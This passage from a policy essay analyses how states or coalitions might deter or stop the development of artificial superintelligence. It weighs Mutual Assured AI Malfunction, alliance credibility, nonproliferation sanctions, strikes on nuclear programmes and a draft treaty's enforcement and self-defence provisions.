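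A coalition can therefore deter by denial, making the project likely to fail, or by punishment, imposing losses unrelated to the project. If the response were a war that caused the state losses worth 900 units, a 10% chance of it would be enough to deter the state. But a war would also hurt the coalition, so the state may not believe the threat. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial the more stable of the two, provided it is likely to work.

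### NATO's Article 5

Article 5 of NATO's treaty covers armed attacks in Europe or North America, so it did not apply when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, in the South Atlantic, from Britain in 1982. The article obliges each member to help the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so a member that sent only medical supplies could claim to have complied. When NATO invoked the article in 2001, its help included radar aircraft that patrolled American skies.

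During the Cold War, the line the Soviet Union was not to cross was fairly clear, and NATO could have seen a Soviet army crossing it. American nuclear weapons could certainly have done the Soviet Union more harm than an attack was worth. It was harder to make the threat to use them believable, since many Europeans shared de Gaulle's doubt that an American president would risk American cities to defend European ones.

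The United States responded by stationing troops where the fighting would start. It sent four more divisions to Western Europe in 1951 and had roughly 400,000 troops there by the mid-1950s. These forces could slow a Soviet advance, and their presence ensured that an invasion would kill Americans from the first day, making it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war.

The garrison in West Berlin served almost entirely this second purpose. About 12,000 American, British and French soldiers held a city surrounded by East Germany and could not have defended it for long. Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. Soviet leaders repeatedly pressured the city but never attacked the garrison.

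Dan Reiter and Paul Poast dispute the value of such small forces in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). They argue that an attacker may overrun the troops and take the ground before help arrives, and that the soldiers' deaths do not oblige a government to fight on. They put more trust in forces large enough to affect the battle. NATO moved in that direction in 2022, when it agreed that its battalions in eastern member states could grow into brigades, which are several times larger.

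### How often defensive pacts work

*Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (Brett Ashley Leeds, 2003) examined pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 1944 and recorded whether one threatened, displayed or used force against the other. A state was less likely to do so when the target's allies had promised to defend it. It was more likely to do so when an ally of its own had promised to join an attack, or when outside powers had promised to stay out. Jesse Johnson and Leeds found in 2011 that defensive pacts also reduced disputes in data running to 2000.

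This is good evidence that attackers consider who is likely to fight them, but weaker evidence that signing a pact would protect any particular state, because states choose their allies, and those that attract strong allies may differ in other ways from those that don't.

Researchers have also counted how often allies keep their promises when war comes. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky put the figure at 27%. In 2000 Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell checked the treaties to see whether each war triggered the allies' specific promises, since a promise to help against Russia does not apply to a war with France. On that basis, allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003 and found a rate of about 50%, with 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. For defensive pacts alone, the rate was 41% over the whole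 period.

These percentages probably understate how reliable alliances are. Attackers prefer victims whose allies they expect to stay out, so weak promises are overrepresented among those tested in war. Alliances that deter every attack are not counted at all. The 22% is therefore not the chance that NATO would fight for Estonia, but it does suggest that a signed promise means little without something like forward troops to back it.

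### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a deterrent for AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government has a strong reason to stop a rival that is close to building ASI, because the rival might lose control of it, or keep control and perhaps neutralise everyone else's nuclear weapons.

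Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rival has the means to sabotage a state's AI project. Frontier developers have poor security, rely on a few hardware suppliers, and need huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury. A rival could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. A state that expects this has less reason to start the project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

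*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty and already describes the position of the AI powers, because states can spy on and sabotage each other without anyone's permission. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement.

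MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would attack first to stop a project, whereas a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that this reverses Cold War deterrence, since the peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM shouldn't have to meet the conditions of nuclear deterrence. Sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody proves who did it.

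In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three premises and gives his own probability for each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The second premise assumes that the first holds, and the third assumes that both do.

| Premise | Delaney's probability | A reason to accept it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has ASI | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
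| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | No American promise could bind a United States that had become dominant | The United States might retaliate and start a wider war |
| The United States backs down | 60% | Americans want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance | Developers might continue at protected sites |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. Small differences in judgement change the result considerably, since 80% for each premise would give 51%. Delaney also acknowledges that the premises affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

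### Where the line lies and who can see it

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. MIRI thinks this is about as late as anyone could respond. The breakout time might be very short, since a company could turn systems that write ordinary software into systems that do AI research. A developer could also automate slightly more of its work each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war. If the line were drawn earlier, some ordinary commercial products would cross it, because any model that is much better at programming is probably also better at AI research.

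Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. That example is not very persuasive, since a rival has little reason to shut down the grid in peacetime and might think it had far more to gain from ASI. Delaney gives a better example. NATO has not specified what a Russian drone or jet would have to do before a member shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Each such incident does limited harm, so both sides can learn from it. If automated research moved quickly, they might not have time to learn this way.

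Rivals must also be able to detect when a state crosses the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, which satellites can find, are an incomplete guide to progress because new algorithms also matter and are much easier to hide. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Spying on a state's AI work, like inspecting it, can also help a rival catch up.

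Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be closer to blackmail than to defence.

The speed of AI progress also matters. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to respond. Delaney points out that the pace has to fall within a certain range, because China will miss progress that is too fast, and the United States may never gain a dominant lead worth attacking if progress is too slow.

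A frightened government might not wait for good evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike is sure to work but does the government 20 units of harm, and that domination by its rival would do it 100. It should strike once it thinks the rival has a 20% chance of achieving dominance. If domination would instead do it 1,000 units of harm, a 2% chance is enough. At that threshold, about 98% of the projects it attacked would never have given the rival dominance. AI Frontiers suggests that one such project could be a national cloud computing service.

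### Whether sabotage would delay enough

Developers watch a training run closely and save copies as they go, so MIRI expects they could notice tampering and return to an earlier copy. A computer worm that destroyed chips would have to spread through varied equipment run by different companies before anyone turned off the power. In the strategy exercises MIRI mentions, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept going, only more slowly. These exercises are weak evidence because they depend on what the players and organisers assume, but they illustrate how sabotage could become routine without stopping anyone.

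Physical attacks are possible too. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The damage was moderate, but CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes extensive disruption to banking and other services. Stopping a superpower's AI programme would be a far larger task. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

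Hendrycks and Khoja think the fragile supply chain for advanced chips makes long delays possible, and that protecting everything would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive. Delaney adds that a saboteur might not have to destroy anything. If China hid malicious code in an American model, or only claimed it had, the US military might not dare to use the model.

Another objection in the RAND critique is harder to answer. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or others destroy it, so if losing the project is the only penalty, it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even then, because they would push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. A state that ignored every warning would also have shown its intentions, which would justify stronger measures. But slowing a determined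 state and learning about it falls short of deterring it.

### Whether the threat would start a war

A threat strong enough to work could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Washington also might not take a Chinese threat seriously, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

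Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials understand artificial superintelligence better. They point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

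Mazarr and his RAND colleagues worried that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to ASI for this danger, and say that agreed lines and gradual escalation would reduce it. Endorsing MAIM would change what governments build, although Hendrycks and Khoja are right that refusing to endorse it would not stop frightened governments from attacking. Delaney lists measures that people who want MAIM to work might favour, such as putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not giving them the strongest protection against hackers. Mazarr would instead have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while the United States hides, disperses and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing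 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to threats against AI progress.

The choice depends largely on how ASI would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances, uneven across fields, so that no single moment would give one country total dominance or make an attack worthwhile. If he is right, MAIM adds danger for little benefit. If automated research instead produced a sudden leap, resilience alone might no longer protect a country. The choice also depends on how likely people think developers are to learn to control ASI. Someone who thinks this nearly impossible without a long pause may accept a considerable risk of war to get one.

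### MIRI's case for prevention

In its essay on coalitions, MIRI argues that some governments and companies want ASI too badly for any threat to deter them. If success is worth 10,000 units instead of 100 and failure still means a loss of 25, trying is a good bet unless the chance of failure is above 99.75%. A coalition would therefore have to make success practically impossible.

Prevention on this scale resembles deterrence by denial, because it makes an attempt almost certain to fail. A developer that cannot get enough chips has little reason to try, whatever it believes about ASI. In its critique of MAIM, MIRI itself recommended a form of deterrence with much earlier red lines, drawn at manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Members could detect a violation long before anyone had ASI, so they would have more time to respond.

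Drawing the line earlier makes the threat to enforce it harder to believe, however. A government might risk a war to stop an ASI that was weeks away, but few would risk one over a data centre that could become dangerous in several years. The MIRI draft's low limit on training has this weakness, since a run slightly above it would probably do no harm. For small violations, members would need responses they could plausibly carry out, such as sanctions or a halt to chip sales.

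### One state's threat or many

A joint threat has some clear advantages over one state's threat. Several intelligence services can check one another's evidence, and a violator would find it harder to replace lost trade or to frighten every member into silence. Most governments would also find it easier to justify an attack if many states had agreed beforehand on the grounds for one. The middle-power proposal depends on joint penalties because few of its likely members, acting alone, could put much pressure on Washington or Beijing.

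How members decide can matter more than how many there are. Suppose each of five members has a 30% chance of responding to a violation, and any one of them could stop the project. If each can act alone and they decide independently, the chance that at least one responds is about 83%. If instead all five must approve a response and each is 80% likely to agree, the chance of a response is only about 33%. But letting members act alone also lets the most nervous one start a war over a false alarm. Real members would not decide independently, because the same fear of nuclear retaliation could hold them all back, and each might hope that another would act.

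Against the United States or China, extra members would add little to a coalition's military threat unless they had substantial forces. They could add more to an economic threat, especially if they supplied chips or chipmaking machines. Members could make that threat more believable by settling the response in advance, much as forward troops left NATO governments less room to stay out of a war. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections already go ahead unless enough members vote to stop them. An AI coalition could likewise suspend chip deliveries to a violator automatically and require a vote to resume them. Suppliers would lose some sales, but this would harm members far less than a war would. It would do little, though, against a state that already had all the chips it needed.

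## How violators and holdouts have been stopped

When a threat does not stop a state, the others have to carry it out or back down. Most of the evidence about what happens next concerns nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s, governments have tried to stop each other from building them with sanctions, sabotage and bombing, and the results have depended heavily on which state they targeted.

### From a breach to a penalty

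When IAEA inspectors find that a state has broken its NPT commitments, they report it to the agency's 35-government board. The board can declare the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order.

| Country | Evidence came to light | Board found a breach | UN sanctions over the programme |
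|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991, after its defeat | July 1991 | Already in force since August 1990, over Kuwait |
| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | October 2006 |
| Iran | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006 |
| Libya | December 2003, when it confessed | March 2004 | None |
| Syria | April 2008 | June 2011 | None |

The UN Security Council did not punish North Korea for its nuclear programme until the country had tested a bomb. It took no action against Syria, which Russia and China protected. Libya escaped punishment because it was already giving up its programme.

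Governments can also impose their own penalties, nearly always at their own discretion (Kaplow 2015). In Kaplow's account, they look at which other nonproliferation agreements a violator has joined to judge whether punishment is likely to change its behaviour. From the 1970s onwards, the US Congress tried to remove some of this discretion by law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a president who has reliable evidence of certain violations must make a formal determination and cannot simply decline to apply the sanctions.

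Congress can later allow a penalty to be waived, as it did with Pakistan. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme. Later that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the penalty, and Pakistan received a $3.2 billion aid package. By the time the United States cut off aid again in 1990, Pakistan could build a nuclear bomb.

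### Why threatened sanctions work better than imposed ones

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, found that since the late 1970s American sanctions had failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of sanctions had deterred other states from starting. Miller used a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of US nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to a Brown University piece titled *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

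Miller explains the poor record of imposed sanctions as a selection effect. A government that depends on the United States for trade or protection has a lot to lose, so it never starts a programme and is never sanctioned. The governments that go ahead are the isolated ones that sanctions hurt least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 governments consider building a bomb. Sixteen depend on the United States and drop the idea. The other four go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Imposed sanctions worked in one case out of four, but the policy as a whole stopped 17 of the 20 governments.

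It is hard to know how many of the 16 would have dropped the idea anyway. In *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) mostly accept that sanctions helped. But Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting sales in the same years, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if the United States had let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same, so the superpowers colluded to stop both groups. If Coe is right, American sanctions worked partly because America's main rival was enforcing the same rule. An AI coalition led by the United States and China would have the same advantage.

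Threats of sanctions can sometimes stop a nuclear programme that has already begun. Miller, in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, concludes from Taiwan and Pakistan that this can happen when a state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. A firm threat then corrects the government's estimate. Sanctions give no new information to an isolated government that expected them from the start.

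A threat also needs a credible promise that the target will escape punishment if it complies. Suppose sanctions would do a government 50 units of harm, and it puts the chance of suffering them at 80% if it continues its programme and 10% if it stops. Stopping then spares it 35 units of harm on average. If it thinks the chance is still 60% after it stops, the benefit of stopping falls to 10 units, although the sanctions are just as severe. Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that the United States has repeatedly failed to make this promise credible. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, but the sanctions remained and the United States still invaded.

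### Libya and North Korea

Libya's dictator, Muammar Gaddafi, had wanted a nuclear bomb since the 1970s. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and suspended them in 1999 after he handed over two suspects. American sanctions continued to keep US companies out of Libya's oil industry. In March 2003 Libyan officials approached Britain, and after nine months of secret talks with the British and Americans, Gaddafi publicly gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft began flying out the nuclear equipment the following month.

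People still argue about what persuaded Gaddafi to give up Libya's nuclear programme. The talks began in March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq, and the seizure of his centrifuge parts that October made the programme harder to deny. But Libya had already offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999. Jacob (2023), who compares Libya with Iraq, Taiwan and Iran, finds that sanctions have at times played a significant part in ending nuclear programmes, either by limiting a state's resources or by changing its motives. A change of motives fits Libya better, since it had enough oil money to pay Khan for centrifuges. Libya also had little to give up, because most of those centrifuges were still in boxes.

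In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. NATO intervened because he was attacking his own people, but other governments noticed that he had already disarmed. North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya had fallen for a trick.

North Korea's case began in 1992, when inspectors' measurements suggested it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let the inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. In 1994 it removed its reactor's fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and the US government seriously considered bombing the site. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said Washington had been prepared to risk a war. But North Korea had thousands of artillery guns within range of the Seoul area, so a war could have killed an enormous number of people even without a nuclear weapon.

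The two governments made a deal instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations. The freeze lasted eight years. Miller blames both sides for the collapse, because the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits and North Korea then began a secret enrichment programme. When the United States confronted it in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and resumed work on plutonium. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

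*From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) finds that policy towards North Korea had limited success when it combined pressure with economic and political incentives. Sanctions became much harsher in 2016 and 2017, when the country already had a working nuclear arsenal. Their effect depended on China, which handled most of North Korea's trade and did not want its neighbour to collapse.

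### Bombing reactors

Attackers have usually struck nuclear sites before the target had a bomb. Lawyers and strategists call such an attack preventive if the danger is distant and pre-emptive if an enemy attack is imminent. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions between 1941 and the early 2010s on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had other causes, such as the Iran-Iraq War. Israel carried out the two surprise attacks in peacetime, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

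On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Israel's government believed that the reactor would soon produce plutonium for nuclear bombs. Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme at the time of the attack. Iraq started a secret one in response. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein increased both the number of scientists and the funding tenfold. Iraq was close to being able to make a nuclear bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991.

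The attack did force Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, since it could no longer learn from the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer therefore calls its effects mixed. Nobody knows whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme later if Israel had not attacked the reactor, and he had many other reasons to want one. But the attack did not end Iraq's effort, which took a lost war and years of inspections and sanctions to stop.

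Syria's nuclear programme seems to have ended with a single raid. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request that the United States bomb it, because he expected a severe backlash. Few governments condemned the raid, and Syria bulldozed the ruins to hide what had stood there. Nobody has shown that Syria tried to rebuild, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult.

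Braut-Hegghammer offers an explanation in her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, based on how advanced a state's program is when it is attacked. A state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, or may not find a supplier willing to try again. A state that is close to making its own nuclear fuel may either give up or rebuild. A state that can already make fuel will rebuild faster and has a new reason to want a bomb, which is to prevent another attack. An attack can also lead a state to continue the work in secret while outsiders wrongly think they have solved the problem. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there have been too few attacks to support a much stronger claim.

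States have planned many more attacks on nuclear programmes than they have carried out. Fuhrmann describes Indian plans to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, one of which Indira Gandhi approved and then cancelled, and a Soviet request for American help against South Africa's programme in the 1970s. He thinks governments are more likely to strike when they have fought the target before and when it is a dictatorship. All the states attacked were undemocratic. Governments hold back when the target has too many sites to destroy, or when they fear a wider war or international isolation.

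### Iran, from sabotage to war

Iran has faced many kinds of pressure, including sabotage. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The United States and Israel had reportedly built it together. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the operation had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, who analysed inspectors' data, argued in 2013 that Iran's total production of enriched uranium had kept rising and that the delay was small at most. The officials had a reason to give a high figure. Even if they were right, the sabotage delayed the programme without changing Iran's aims.

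The 2015 nuclear agreement made better use of the delay. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, and the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, here the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year. President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. A year later, Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, most of the way to the 90% usually used in bombs.

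On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex near Isfahan. Trump said the plants were "obliterated". According to a preliminary American intelligence assessment leaked within days, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years.

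Iran's uranium stockpile mattered more than the buildings that were bombed. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but at the end of 2025 they still could not visit the bombed enrichment plants or confirm where the uranium was. The bombing destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but it also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme.

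UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through an unusual procedure called snapback. Any remaining party to the 2015 nuclear agreement could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in August. Russia and China could not block the sanctions, but snapback did not make them enforce the sanctions either. Both declared the result invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions.

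The United States and Israel took further action against Iran's nuclear programme in 2026. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran might respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry much of the Gulf's oil. In September 2026 CNAS was tracking how oil prices moved with traffic through the strait and with diplomacy around a "US-Iran war". These events are hard to reconcile with the claim that one night of bombing in 2025 had settled the matter. Iran's intentions are harder to judge. American intelligence agencies said in early 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, but Braut-Hegghammer had written in 2011 that an attack could persuade a divided leadership in Tehran to build one.

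### Who could be coerced

Governments have succeeded in stopping violators and holdouts mostly when those states needed something from them. South Korea and Taiwan could not replace American protection. Bell et al. (2023) list troop deployments, arms transfers and civilian nuclear cooperation among the tools the United States has used, all of which it could withhold. Libya wanted to rejoin the world economy. Pakistan also depended on American aid, but it escaped because for a decade the United States needed Pakistan too. North Korea, which also escaped, had China's protection and could do terrible damage to Seoul.

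No one has ever forced a nuclear-armed great power to disarm. In 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about joint measures against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. China tested its first bomb the next year. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during a border conflict in 1969 but did not. A nuclear-armed great power can destroy cities in return, veto any UN penalty, and survive sanctions that would ruin a smaller economy. Such sanctions would also do heavy damage to its trading partners.

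Most countries would be in South Korea's position on AI, because they buy their advanced chips abroad and would know before starting a banned project that they could lose the supply. Miller's work suggests that a coalition should threaten to cut off chips before any country has stockpiled them, and make clear that countries that comply will keep their supply.

Braut-Hegghammer's account of bombing applies fairly well to AI. A government with one large data centre full of imported chips resembles Syria, since it could not easily replace the chips. One with its own chip factories and engineers resembles Iran. But copied model weights would be an even bigger problem than the missing uranium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary drive. Attacking the data centre where engineers trained it would not destroy copies elsewhere. Force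 would therefore be most useful before a dangerous training run finished, when the evidence of danger would be weakest.

### The MIRI draft's dispute process

Scher and colleagues' draft is meant to avoid the long delays of nuclear enforcement. Under Article XI, a member accused of cheating by another member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council and ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the offender to surrender chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

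Article XII defines these actions, which include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may use them against any state or group, inside or outside the coalition, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build ASI in violation of the draft's rules. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government.

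Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Both cases show that states do sabotage or attack other states' nuclear programs, but neither was a clear success. The rule against regime change is a sensible response to what happened in Libya. However, a leader would have to trust the rule, and no treaty could guarantee that the attackers would obey it.

Members also agree not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but the draft does not require the Council's approval beforehand. Scher and colleagues hope answers within five days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they admit that no agreement can stop a government from acting when it thinks its security requires it.

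### Self-defence under the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on Article 51, arguing that ASI would threaten every state so quickly that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

This is a large extension of existing law. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, often citing an 1842 formula that the need must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation. Far fewer accept force against a danger that might appear in several years. When Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Governments' silence after the 2007 raid on Syria may show that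 they have become more tolerant, but few said the raid was lawful.

A training run is also not an armed attack, even if the resulting model could later kill people. Someone who believes, as MIRI does, that nobody could respond after ASI exists will think the law should treat a threat as imminent when the last chance to stop it arrives. If the law did, other governments could make the same argument about any weapon they feared and decide for themselves when the last chance had come.

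The draft's legal position is stronger against its own members, who would have consented to Protective Actions when they joined. International law generally lets a state agree to foreign military action on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers still disagree about whether consent given years in advance holds if the government objects when the troops arrive, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties.

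A state that never joined the agreement has not consented to its terms, so the coalition's safest course against it would be to get the Security Council's approval. The United States and China both have permanent seats, so they would need only nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The draft lists an appeal to the Council as one option to try before force, but does not make force depend on the result.

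### When the violator is the United States or China

The draft's process fails in the most important cases, those involving the United States or China. Because the Executive Council acts only by consensus, either country could block an inspection, a finding against itself, or a recommended penalty. The other could still accuse it and take Protective Actions, including an attack, on its own authority, then block any finding that it had acted improperly.

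Both have nuclear weapons, and a government that had just lost its data centres and denied cheating would have little reason to keep a promise not to retaliate. Each side would therefore be back to relying on threats of sabotage, as MAIM describes. The draft would mainly add more evidence from inspectors and an agreed definition of the offence. These would help prevent a strike over a misunderstanding, but they would not make a strike on a nuclear power less dangerous.

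An automatic suspension of chip deliveries would work like snapback, because the accused could not veto it. A suspension would hurt China more than the United States as long as American companies and their close partners dominate the supply chain, so Beijing would probably ask for something comparable, such as control over its rare earth exports. Russia and China's refusal to recognise the sanctions on Iran suggests that suppliers would still have to be willing to enforce the automatic penalty.

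A nuclear power has occasionally corrected a violation because it wanted something else from its accuser. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviets claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space. The United States refused to complete the START treaty until they dealt with the radar, and in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to tear it down. Reaching that point took six years and required a Soviet leader who badly wanted better relations. The delay was safe because the radar was unfinished, but a developer could finish a banned AI training run in weeks, long before similar pressure took effect.

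## How long such coalitions last and how they end

A coalition can end without anyone cheating, because the danger disappears, a member leaves while the danger remains, or the terms go out of date as technology and the balance of power change. Scher and colleagues think a halt to dangerous AI development might have to last for decades, which would leave a long time for any of these things to happen.

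### Victory and separate peace

MIRI writes in its essay on coalitions that coalitions last only as long as the threat they face. The 1941 alliance against Germany fits this well. Britain and the Soviet Union signed a twenty-year treaty of alliance in 1942. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and within days the United States sharply cut its aid shipments to the Soviet Union. In March 1947 President Truman asked Congress for money to keep Greece and Turkey out of Soviet control, and in June 1948 Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The treaty with Britain had long since stopped mattering when the Soviet Union cancelled it in 1955.

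Many coalitions break up before the threat is gone. The founders of the Holy League called it perpetual in 1571. That October its ships destroyed most of the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto, but the Ottomans built a new one over the winter. Venice had joined to save Cyprus, which had already fallen, and the war was ruining its trade. Spain was more interested in North Africa. In March 1573 Venice made a separate peace, gave up Cyprus and paid the Ottomans an indemnity.

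China's United Front broke down because its members, the Nationalists and the Communists, were thinking about their next war with each other. By 1941 the fighting against Japan had been close to a stalemate for two years, and the Communists had used the time to expand behind Japanese lines. That January, Nationalist troops surrounded a Communist column of about 9,000 soldiers in Anhui province and killed or captured most of them. The two parties largely stopped cooperating, though neither made peace with Japan or formally ended the front. They returned to full civil war in 1946.

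A state could not follow Venice's example and buy peace from an uncontrolled ASI. The Chinese case is more worrying because members of an AI coalition would know that the halt was meant to end, and each would want to be ahead when it did. They could build power stations, train engineers and stockpile chipmaking machines without breaking a limit on AI training. MIRI counts planning for the aftermath as a strength of coalitions, but rivals also plan for it by preparing to fight each other.

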